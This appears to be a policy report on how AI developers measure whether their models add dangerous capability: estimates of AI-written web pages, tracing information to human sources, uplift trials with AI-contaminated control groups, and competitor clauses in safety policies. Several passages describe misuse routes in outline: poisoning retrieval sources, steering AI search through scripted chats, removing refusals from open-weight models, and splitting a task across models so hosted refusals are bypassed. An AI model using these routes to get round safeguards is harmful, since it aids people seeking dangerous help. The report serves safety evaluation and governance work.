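Marketing firms have concentrated on new pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles and lists through three detectors and found that around half of new articles had been mainly AI-written since early 2025. Graphite's earlier study used a single detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The newer figures are 3.3 points lower on average. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports results from the software company Ahrefs, which used its own detector and counted pages with any AI text.

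| Estimate | Pages covered | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | All languages, old and new | Written or edited by AI | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English only, old and new | Written or edited by AI | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English, old and new | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Graphite, early 2025 to March 2026 | New English articles and lists | Mainly written by AI | About half |
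| Law, April 2025 | New pages | Any AI text | 74.2% |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Some figures cover all pages and others only new ones, and a page where a model corrected two sentences counts in the last row but not in Graphite's.

None of these estimates measures whether the AI text added new information. A locksmith may write a guide from thirty years' experience and have a chatbot tidy her English. A detector could flag both her guide and the machine-written article about the flaw, though only the article contains information that came from a model. The estimates also average over all subjects, so the share among pages about weapons or break-ins could be much higher or lower. They therefore can't establish whether AI has put dangerous new information on the web.

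Estimates by type of site help with guessing where AI-written pages are. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu. It was 11.6% on the few hundred sites the rest of the web links to most, and 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as small-business and personal sites.

### How often AI search answers cite such pages

Obscure sites matter because AI search engines cite them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages these engines cite, found that 27.8% of the citations in Microsoft's Copilot led to pages its detector labelled as AI-generated. The 25 largest sites accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources, and the rest came from many smaller ones.

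Other estimates differ, mostly because they use different thresholds for calling a page AI-written. Ong (2025), in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, classified 3.6% of 500,000 pages cited in Google's AI Overviews as purely AI, 8.6% as purely human and 87.8% as mixed. The title's claim depends on counting mixed pages as AI-generated. According to Ahrefs' detector, which the company sells, about 36% of the pages were more than 40% AI-written. Graphite's more reassuring estimate, reported in Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, is that people wrote 82% of the articles that chatbots cite.

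Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Musk launched in October 2025, is a well-known example of a site written by AI. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions in The Guardian's tests. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes a report by The Verge that it remained a minor source overall. Researchers compared nearly 18,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages with their Grokipedia counterparts, and Trinity College Dublin says that many were very similar, while a substantial subset diverged markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. An AI search answer that cites Grokipedia may therefore be repeating something people wrote on Wikipedia or something with no human source, and the citation looks the same either way.

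People can also plant pages on purpose. In controlled experiments for *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) added adversarial pages to a search system's source material. An older keyword-matching method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while ranking systems built on language models suppressed more of it. Some marketers have discussed influencing search rankings by scripting Grok conversations that mention their products. Someone who wanted dangerous information to look public could try the same method.

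### Checking where the information came from

The checks below take time and aren't needed for information about an ordinary lock. They are worth doing when the information is dangerous and the developer's decision depends on whether it is already public. The last check can't settle whether AI wrote the page, so it comes after the ones that can.

A reviewer can start by looking for a copy of the page archived before late 2022. The Wayback Machine and Common Crawl both keep dated copies. AI had written very little of the web before ChatGPT was released that November. When Visokay and colleagues ran 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021 through Pangram 4, a commercial detector, it flagged two as AI-written. The reviewer has to read the archived copy, since the owner may have put new text at an old address. If the copy contains the information in similar form, a person almost certainly wrote it and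 the checking can stop.

Not finding an old copy is much weaker evidence, because archives miss many pages, especially those behind paywalls or logins, and a lock that went on sale in 2025 can't have a page from 2021. A recent archived copy doesn't show who wrote the text, since the Internet Archive also holds more than 130,000 conversations with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*.

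Next, the reviewer looks for an independent human source, one whose author could have known the information without asking a model. For the lock, that might be a locksmith's video of the flaw, a conference talk or a notice from the manufacturer. The reviewer follows each page's references back until they reach a person who did the work or there are no more references to follow. Ten pages that copy one another count as one source. Several AI-written pages that agree are not much better, because models trained on similar text can give similar answers. If a human source turns up, the developer should cite it instead of the AI-written page.

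A locksmith might read a model's explanation of how to open a lock, try it on twenty locks and publish a video showing that it works. She is then a human source for a tested method, and a burglar could learn it from her. I would therefore count her video as freely available information when judging a single request. I would leave it out of the baseline when measuring how much AI systems have added, because without the model she would have had nothing to test.

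The next step is to check the author and the date. A named author with a record in the field suggests that a person wrote the page. A shared AI conversation is easy to recognize because it is on the AI company's own website. Dates are less reliable, since most pages have none in their code and an owner can change the one that readers see. Comparing the earliest archived copy of each page helps. If a blog post appeared a week after a shared conversation and has the same ten steps in the same order, its author probably copied them.

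The main AI-text detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text from sources it had not trained on, but only 36% of AI text in other languages. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

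The reliability of a flag depends on how common AI text is on that kind of page. If the detector checks 1,000 English pages, of which 328 contain AI text (the share Visokay and colleagues estimated), it catches about 238 of those and wrongly flags about 30 of the others, so nearly nine in ten flagged pages contain AI text. Of the 732 pages it passes, about 90, or one in eight, also contain AI text. On 1,000 government pages, of which 58 contain AI text, the same error rates would give about 42 correct flags and 42 false ones, so only about half the flagged pages would contain AI text. Lightly edited pages are harder to catch, so the real results would be somewhat worse.

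Even a perfect detector would judge only a page's wording, not where its information came from. It could miss a method that someone took from a model and put into her own words, and flag a locksmith's own method because he used AI to tidy his English.

If none of these checks finds a human origin, the reviewer should record the origin as unknown. If the information is dangerous, a developer that excludes AI sources from the baseline should then exclude the page too. This will sometimes exclude something a person did discover, and an honest user will get a refusal as a result. On harmless subjects, it makes more sense to include the page by default.

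### Which baselines need the check

A 2021 baseline avoids the problem because it excludes a 2025 article whether a person or an AI wrote it. A 2023 baseline is slightly affected, depending on the month, since AI text was already on 7% of .com pages by early 2024. Under a floating baseline, it doesn't matter whether AI wrote the page, because the model that wrote it counts as a source anyway.

AI-written web pages are a problem for a baseline that admits every source except AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets such a baseline. It leaves out risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", as long as the source is not a foundation model, and this wording can be read in two ways. The reviewer's article about the lock would show the difficulty if it had concerned a weapon and so fallen within the law.

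On one reading, the source is the place where the public can get the information. A web page is not a foundation model, so the article counts even if it repeats a model's output word for word. This reading is more literal and easier to apply, because a developer only needs to find the page. The law also gives no method for tracing who wrote a page.

On the other reading, the source is where the information came from. The article doesn't count because it only passes on a model's output, and neither does a forum post in which a person pastes the answer. The word "otherwise" supports this reading, since information that is public only because a model's answer was posted is hardly public apart from the model. The apparent purpose of the condition supports it too. If copying an answer to a website were enough, a developer's own model could create the page that removes its risk from the legal definition,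 and the words "other than a foundation model" would exclude very little.

The second reading seems better, but no court appears to have chosen between them, and a developer could defend the first in good faith. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that left a risk out of its published assessment because of one anonymous article would struggle to defend that as reasonable if it had never checked where the article came from. A dated record showing that it had looked for an older copy and a human source would put it in a much stronger position, whichever reading a court adopts.

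## Measuring what people can do without AI

Tracing a page back to a human author helps a developer decide whether one piece of information is public. To measure how much more people can do with a whole model, developers can run an uplift trial, which needs a control group working without AI. That group is getting harder to arrange because AI answers now appear in ordinary search results.

### How an uplift trial works

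Suppose researchers want to know how much a model helps beginners open a practice lock. They recruit 200 people who have never picked a lock and randomly assign them to two groups of 100. Everyone gets the same lock, the same picks and an hour. The control group may use books, videos and the web, and the treatment group may also use the model. Someone who doesn't know which group each person was in then checks the locks. If 10 people in the control group and 30 in the treatment group succeed, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 3.

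People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for example by being more patient or better with technical instructions. Random assignment spreads those differences about equally across both groups, apart from chance differences, which matter less as the groups get larger.

A trial measures uplift over whatever its control group could actually use, regardless of the baseline in a company's policy. If the policy names the tools of 2021 but the controls search Google in 2026 with AI summaries switched on, the trial measures uplift over Google in 2026. Anthropic argues that researchers should compare an AI model with the "most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet. That instruction was fairly clear in 2024, when RAND and OpenAI published early studies that also used the internet as the comparison. It no longer is, because a search engine may now answer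 with a language model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial took place in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew whether beginners could use that ability to get results in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A METR researcher helped run the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum was one of its funders.

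Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core sequence, which models how someone would make a virus from its genetic code. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. An independent statistician ran the random assignment. Two coordinators shuffled the groups' samples before passing them on, so the assessors couldn't tell whose work they were judging.

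Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference of one person could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

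After the trial, the researchers therefore devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. The estimated ratio for a typical task was about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model's help might have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. Other results also favored the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the controls, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the controls reached the step.

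The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about later models, or about people with more practice using AI. Participants had access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 for the last two weeks, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet-only control group to complete the core sequence, nearly twice the share that did. Developers who ask experts to estimate the baseline, instead of running a control group, could easily make an error of that size.

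### What the internet-only group could open

Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the controls in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as people who "could only use the internet (e.g., Google, YouTube)". The full paper describes much tighter rules. Firewalls on the network and on the study's laptops and phones blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Controls could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, public databases, preprints and open textbooks. They could read forums such as Reddit but not post, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that controls could not ask an expert or a friend with access to a chatbot.

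These rules come close to a baseline of every source except AI, but the firewalls worked only during sessions. Outside them, the researchers forbade homework and AI help but had to rely on participants to obey. In the exit survey, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had used one once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no data. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change the conclusions.

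Hong and colleagues also set no rule about web pages written by AI, and a firewall can't remove those from ordinary websites. This probably made little difference in their trial. Textbooks and videos have covered growing cells for decades, so an AI-written page would mostly repeat what people had already published, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. It could matter for a task whose key step no person had described.

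### Control groups in two other trials

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based tasks rather than laboratory work. Over tasks lasting up to 13 hours, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The team's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). The researchers barred controls from using language models and told them to avoid Google's AI summaries by searching in its "Web" tab, which is free but depends on everyone remembering to click it. They logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating unlikely because most people on the written tasks were hourly staff who worked on site and received no bonus for doing well. Ten of the 57 participants were not randomly assigned and instead served as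 their own comparison, alternating between working with and without AI.

On one long virology problem, the resources given to the control group may have determined the result. Everyone received the published paper describing the underlying method. Controls scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, so the model's advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper replaced most of the help a model would otherwise have given by finding the right source. The task had other faults, including a missing part of the instructions, so this explanation is only plausible. A few participants also found questions from two of the tests posted in full online, and the team stopped using one of those tests early.

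Anthropic gives much less detail about its own control group. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using a version of Claude without safeguards averaged 63% and the control group averaged 25%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It considered 2.53 close enough to 2.8 that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

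The controls had "basic internet resources", but Anthropic did not specify in the model's system card (its published safety report) whether those included AI search summaries. It also wrote that participants "could use any software tools", but not whether this applied to the controls. Google was already showing AI Overviews on some searches that spring, and an outside assessor can't tell whether Anthropic blocked them.

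Even so, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers for which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed a trial of this kind in its July 2025 comparison.

### How contamination shrinks the measured uplift

Contamination is a medical researcher's word for what happens when the control group gets the treatment. In the lock trial, 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. Now suppose that 40% of the control group in effect uses AI, because the search engine answers their questions with a language model. That 40% succeeds at the AI group's rate and the other 60% at the rate without AI, so the control group scores

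0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 6% + 12% = 18%.

The treatment group still scores 30%. The measured gain falls from 20 points to 12, and the ratio from 3 to about 1.7, although the model is as helpful as before. If the developer requires stronger safeguards at a gain of 15 points, the model no longer needs them. In general, when contaminated controls get the same help as the treatment group, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by the share of controls who stayed uncontaminated, so it would be zero if every control used AI search. The baseline in a developer's trial could therefore change without anybody deciding to change it, even if the baseline in its policy is fixed.

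Contamination also greatly increases the number of participants a trial needs. By the usual standard, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs about 60 people per group to tell 10% from 30%, but about 195 per group to tell 18% from 30%. A trial with 60 people per group would often miss the smaller difference, and a developer might then report that it had found no significant uplift.

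A researcher who knows the share of contaminated controls can recover the true gain by dividing the measured gain by the uncontaminated share, here 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. The correction goes wrong if the share is a guess or if AI search helps less than the model under test. If search summaries raise success only to 20%, the control group scores 14% and the measured gain is 16 points. Dividing by 0.6 would then give almost 27 points, when the true gain is 20.

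The known contamination in the laboratory trial is too small to hide a large effect. Four controls admitted using AI, and seven had no data. If all eleven had received the same help as the AI group, 14% of the controls would have been contaminated, and the 13.6-point gap in cell culture would have been about 16 points without that contamination. This is only a rough guide, because the participants who broke the rules most often may also be the least likely to admit it.

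In a small trial, one person can change the result. If one of ten controls in Anthropic's trial had used AI and scored 63%, the average for the group with Claude, the other nine must have averaged about 21% for the control group to reach 25%. Compared with those nine, the Claude group's score would be about 3.0 times as high instead of 2.53, which is above Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. There is no evidence that this happened, and the margins of plus or minus 13 points that Anthropic reports for both groups allow for much more error than one contaminated control would introduce. But AI summaries on a few search queries could be enough to move a result this close to the threshold across it.

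### Four remedies and what they cost

Researchers can try to keep AI out of the control group, find a control group from before AI, or measure the effect of other AI systems openly.

| Remedy | What the controls represent | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Block AI sites and search summaries | People using today's web without AI tools | Uplift looks too small if some AI gets through |
| Use an archived web | People using the web of a past date, with gaps | Uplift looks too large because the archive is harder to use |
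| Reuse an older control group | People who took part in the earlier trial | Either direction, if the conditions have changed |
| Add a group with an open-weight model | People with a rival AI system, next to a no-AI group | The gap between the two AI groups is hard to measure |

Blocking AI tools is the most practical remedy, as Hong and colleagues showed over eight weeks. The firewall requires study devices, supervised sessions and a block list that is updated as ordinary websites add AI tools. Hong and colleagues' list already had to cover Reddit's AI answers. A threshold that refers to a world without AI calls for this comparison, even though hardly anyone searches without AI any more, which would be a serious fault in a study meant to predict what people will do next year.

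**An archived web** would keep out AI-written pages as well as AI tools. The researchers would give controls only pages saved before a chosen date, from a collection such as the Wayback Machine or Common Crawl. Neither comes with the search engine people used at the time, so the researchers would have to build one. They would also lose many pages behind logins and most of the videos, a serious loss given how highly both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube. Controls would therefore do worse than real people did on the chosen date, so the model would look more helpful than it is. A cautious developer might accept that overestimate, although it could lead to filters that a fair test would not justify.

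Older control results cost almost nothing to reuse, and later AI products can't contaminate them. But small changes in a trial move the control group's score. In November 2025, Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4.5 gave experts with doctoral-level training four days to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. The trial for Opus 4 had allowed two days, and the new controls scored higher than the old ones. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the control group from its own trial, which put the uplift for Opus 4.5 at 1.97.

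The published scores and ratios imply control averages of about 0.34 in the new trial and 0.27 in the old one. Against the old controls, Opus 4.5's score of 0.668 would have given a ratio of about 2.4. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal, so whether the result passed that threshold depended on the choice of control group. The marking can also change between trials. Deloitte had updated its marking scheme by the time of the Opus 4 weapons trial, and Anthropic restated an earlier model's uplift to match. A developer that wants to reuse old controls needs to keep the same time limit, type of participant and task, and have the old answers marked again alongside the new ones.

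Adding a third group to a study helps address the argument that people could use another model anyway. One group works without AI, another has access to the best open-weight model, and the third has access to the new hosted model. OpenAI's gpt-oss study compared models' test scores, whereas this design compares what people achieve. Suppose 10% succeed without AI, 24% with the open model and 30% with the hosted one. The hosted model's gain over no AI is 20 points, which is the figure to compare with a capability threshold. Its gain over the open model is 6 points, which bears on how much its safeguards can achieve. Reporting both gains prevents the smaller one from obscuring the larger.

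Adding the extra group increases the number of participants needed by far more than half. Distinguishing 24% from 30% by the same statistical standard takes about 855 people per group, or more than 2,500 in all, and the largest public laboratory trial had 153. A trial of ordinary size could show that the open model helps a lot compared with no AI, but not that the hosted model adds nothing. A developer that treats an inconclusive difference as no difference would make the same mistake as with a contaminated control group.

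The researchers also have to decide how participants get access to the open model. If staff install it and remove its refusals, the trial measures the help available to someone who has already done both. If participants must find and set up a model themselves, some will fail, and the result will be closer to the help a beginner could readily get. Either way, the no-AI group needs a firewall, since otherwise all three groups would be using AI.

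For most developers, a control group properly blocked from using AI is the sensible minimum. Adding an open-weight group is worthwhile when a company intends to cite an open model as a reason for weaker safeguards, because that argument depends on how much more the company's own model helps people than the open one does.

### What a developer can claim about 2021

No trial can fully recreate the conditions of 2021, the baseline year in OpenAI's biology threshold. If researchers block AI, participants can still use the textbooks, videos and forum posts that people have published since then. If researchers limit participants to archived web pages, they exclude the newer material but restore only part of the old web and none of its search engines. The earliest human studies that Hong and colleagues cite date from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so there appears to be no older control group to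 use for these tasks.

The participants have changed too. A student who takes part in 2026 may have learned biology with a chatbot's help, and a firewall doesn't remove that knowledge. In the laboratory trial, everyone, including the controls, had four hours of training in how to use language models before the random assignment. Researchers can at most describe their controls as people without AI during the task.

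Most of these differences make today's controls better equipped than a novice was in 2021, so a trial that blocks AI will probably understate the uplift over 2021. OpenAI's assumption of "unlimited access" has the opposite effect, because Hong and colleagues' controls had public databases and open textbooks but not a university library's subscriptions. A developer can fix this by paying for the journals. Searching the web may also have become harder as low-quality pages have multiplied, which would leave today's controls less well equipped than they seem.

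If the controls have good library access and the firewall holds, the measured gain is best read as a rough minimum. With a threshold of 15 points, a measured gain of 20 shows that the model has crossed it, even if the true gain over 2021 is 25. But a measured gain of 12 doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, because a 2021 comparison might have given 16. The treatment group can also gain less than the model makes possible. On many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models working alone scored higher than the novices using them, so more practiced users might have gained more.

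An honest claim would therefore state the conditions of the trial and present any comparison with 2021 as an inference. In 2026, describing a control group only as "internet-only" does not specify the baseline. A company could instead state that in the summer of 2026, novices with its model had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than novices using the web, library journals and videos with AI tools blocked, and that it expects the gain over 2021 tools to be at least as large. It should also report how many controls admitted using AI, how many gave no answer, and what the gain would be if everyone who gave no answer had used it.

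## Responding when a competitor releases a less protected model

If an uplift trial shows that a company's hosted model adds little to what people can already do with a rival's open-weight model, a competitor clause in the company's safety policy may let it lower its safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly judged risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

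### OpenAI's conditions

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case where another developer produces a system with High or Critical capability and does not protect it with comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, such as biology, on four conditions:

- It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
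- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and it does set a limit on the scale from the first section. If OpenAI's model scores 6 and a rival releases one that scores 14, OpenAI could go no higher than 13. Other companies with the same clause would have the same limit, so the worst available system would stay at 14 however many of them used it. Going from 6 to 13 would still be a large loss of protection, and only the condition about overall risk could prevent it.

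The last condition matters much less when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can remove that model's refusals. Even a hosted model with a single weak filter would be better protected.

Section 4.3 does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if a competitor repairs those on its hosted model. OpenAI could fix this by giving each adjustment an expiry date, after which it would have to confirm the situation again.

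When the policy came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, though OpenAI would still have to meet the conditions. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new policy, AI Lab Watch called the section good but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival. It argued that a promise to make the change public was better than no promise, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

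Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and the company does not appear to have published the rewrite it announced in August.

### Anthropic's clause and what replaced it

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to any case where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because the increase in risk attributable to it would be "small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of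 risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and colleagues found the same wording in the May 2025 version.

The 2026 rewrite dropped that clause and changed the policy around it. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. The 2025 version already had the exception for less protected rivals, so the introduction to version 3.4 isn't quite accurate in describing the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard" to other developers.

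The new commitments about competitors, in an appendix, mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it falls short of them. A single careless competitor at that level is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. When a careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

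The policy is firmer on help with known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says it expects to keep its current protections, which include filters and access controls, or replace them with equally robust ones, regardless of what other companies do. So a competitor's release gives Anthropic no stated reason to weaken its protection against novices, but it could give OpenAI one. Both companies can rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did.

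Competitors can still affect Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies continuing partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models and protections with those of competitors in the report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. GovAI notes that the reports assess overall as well as marginal risk, so Anthropic can use them to signal that it considers the industry's total risk too high.

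### Looser language elsewhere

The other four companies set out fewer terms. The table gives the wording that Williams and colleagues collected, together with Anthropic's current policy.

| Company and date of policy | Compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that area |
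| Anthropic, July 2026 | Competitors' models and protections | The decision to continue, with extra disclosure and approval |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | The recommended level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches Meta's critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
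| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, "such as internet search" | Whether the model reaches a capability threshold |

Google DeepMind's clause concerns security against theft of the model's weights. The company may recommend a lower level of security if its model can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. It also says some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. In February 2025 it went further, saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones, but it removed that line in September. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the September version, and Google marked their post as updated on 17 April 2026, so an assessor should check the current text before relying on the earlier wording.

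Under Meta's test, a model meets the critical threshold only if the harmful outcome would not occur without it. If two companies each have a model that could bring about the same catastrophe, neither is necessary for it, so under a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Amazon's wording doesn't settle whether "internet search" includes AI search answers, so its baseline could float without anybody revising the policy.

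No company appears to have announced that it has lowered its safeguards under one of these provisions. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not done so, because it has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, but weaker evidence for companies that have made no such promise. Anthropic wrote in its current policy that the situation it most fears, in which careful developers pause while others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

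### Fixed thresholds with floating safeguards

A company can keep its capability thresholds fixed while letting its safeguards change, as OpenAI does with its 2021 comparison in biology. Anthropic also still uses a past date in one place, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. That threshold depends on whether a model can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise need, and a footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

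Suppose a company requires strong safeguards for models that provide an uplift of at least 15 points over 2021 tools. Its new model provides 20, and an open-weight model already provides 18. Under a fixed threshold, the company must classify its model as dangerous and then decide how to respond. It may argue that a filter would prevent little harm because people could get 18 of the 20 points elsewhere. Under Microsoft's approach, the company compares its model with open models earlier, when deciding whether the model has a dangerous capability at all. An assessor might then record an uplift of 2 points and never consider safeguards.

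OpenAI's biology threshold is fixed, but its process for judging safeguards has a gap. Section 4.2 of its framework has the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of section 4.3's conditions applies to that ordinary review. The group could conclude that a modest filter is enough partly because a rival has none, and OpenAI might not consider this an adjustment that it needs to acknowledge. OpenAI could close the gap by publishing how much the rival's model contributed to each decision.

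### Three judgements about the rival

To show that lowering its safeguards wouldn't add to total risk, a company has to determine whether the other model has crossed a capability threshold and has equivalent safeguards, and whether total risk would stay roughly the same after the change. Williams and colleagues found no explanation in the companies' policies of how they would make these judgements.

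Companies find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, it added them. Uncertainty about a rival's model can have the opposite effect, because a company could treat a dangerous rival model as a reason to reduce its own protections. The cautious approach is therefore to assume that a rival's model has not crossed the threshold until someone shows that it has. OpenAI's phrase "rigorously confirm" fits this approach.

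A company can assess a competitor's open-weight model more easily than a hosted one. It can download the open-weight model, remove its refusals and run the same tests that it runs on its own models. With a hosted model, it may have to rely on published scores, which can come from different tests or exaggerate the model's performance.

Comparing safeguards is also simpler for open models, since users can remove any protections the developer trained in. A hosted rival may have protections that outsiders can't see. A tester who gets dangerous help from one could conclude that it has no safeguards, even if the provider flags such accounts and closes them within an hour. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

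The third judgement is the hardest, whichever kind of rival released the model. The company has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase in total risk, and then which safeguards it can relax, and by how much, without causing one.

### Whether misuse would stay the same

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Would-be attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues assume that the models are equally capable, and they don't claim that the list is complete.

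Many people know that open-weight models exist, but far fewer know which of them can help with a particular dangerous task. An attacker who doesn't know may ask the most famous chatbot instead, get a refusal and give up. OpenAI's promise of public acknowledgement could therefore help attackers, because a detailed announcement that a named rival's model gives dangerous help without safeguards would tell them where to go. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publicly naming only the capability area and giving the evidence to a government institute that tests models.

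How easily an attacker can switch models depends on who the attacker is. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but may be relatively hard when someone moves from a hosted model to an open one. In the earlier example about the unpublished lock flaw, 12 of 100 beginners got a usable explanation from an open model. Suppose a hosted model that all 100 already use stops refusing, and 60 get a usable explanation from it. The number of beginners who can exploit the flaw rises from 12 to at least 60. If the attackers are instead 100 professional teams, and 95 could already use the open model, the change helps at most 5 more. A company could reasonably claim that the change makes little difference to professionals, but the same claim about beginners would be wrong.

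Williams and colleagues rate the last condition, that attackers gain nothing by combining models, as unlikely to hold. They cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). Two models with similar overall scores can be good at different things. For example, an open model might handle the first seven steps of a ten-step task, while a hosted model could handle the last seven but refuses. Someone with only the open model gets stuck at step eight. If the hosted model's company relaxes its refusals because the two models are "equally capable", that person can use the hosted model to finish.

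Attackers may also get useful help from a hosted model by giving it only the difficult but innocent-seeming parts of a task and leaving the rest to an open model that doesn't refuse. The hosted model's refusals then stop less than they seem to, which weakens the argument for relying on them alone. This isn't a reason to remove them, because attackers would then get help with the difficult and openly harmful parts too.

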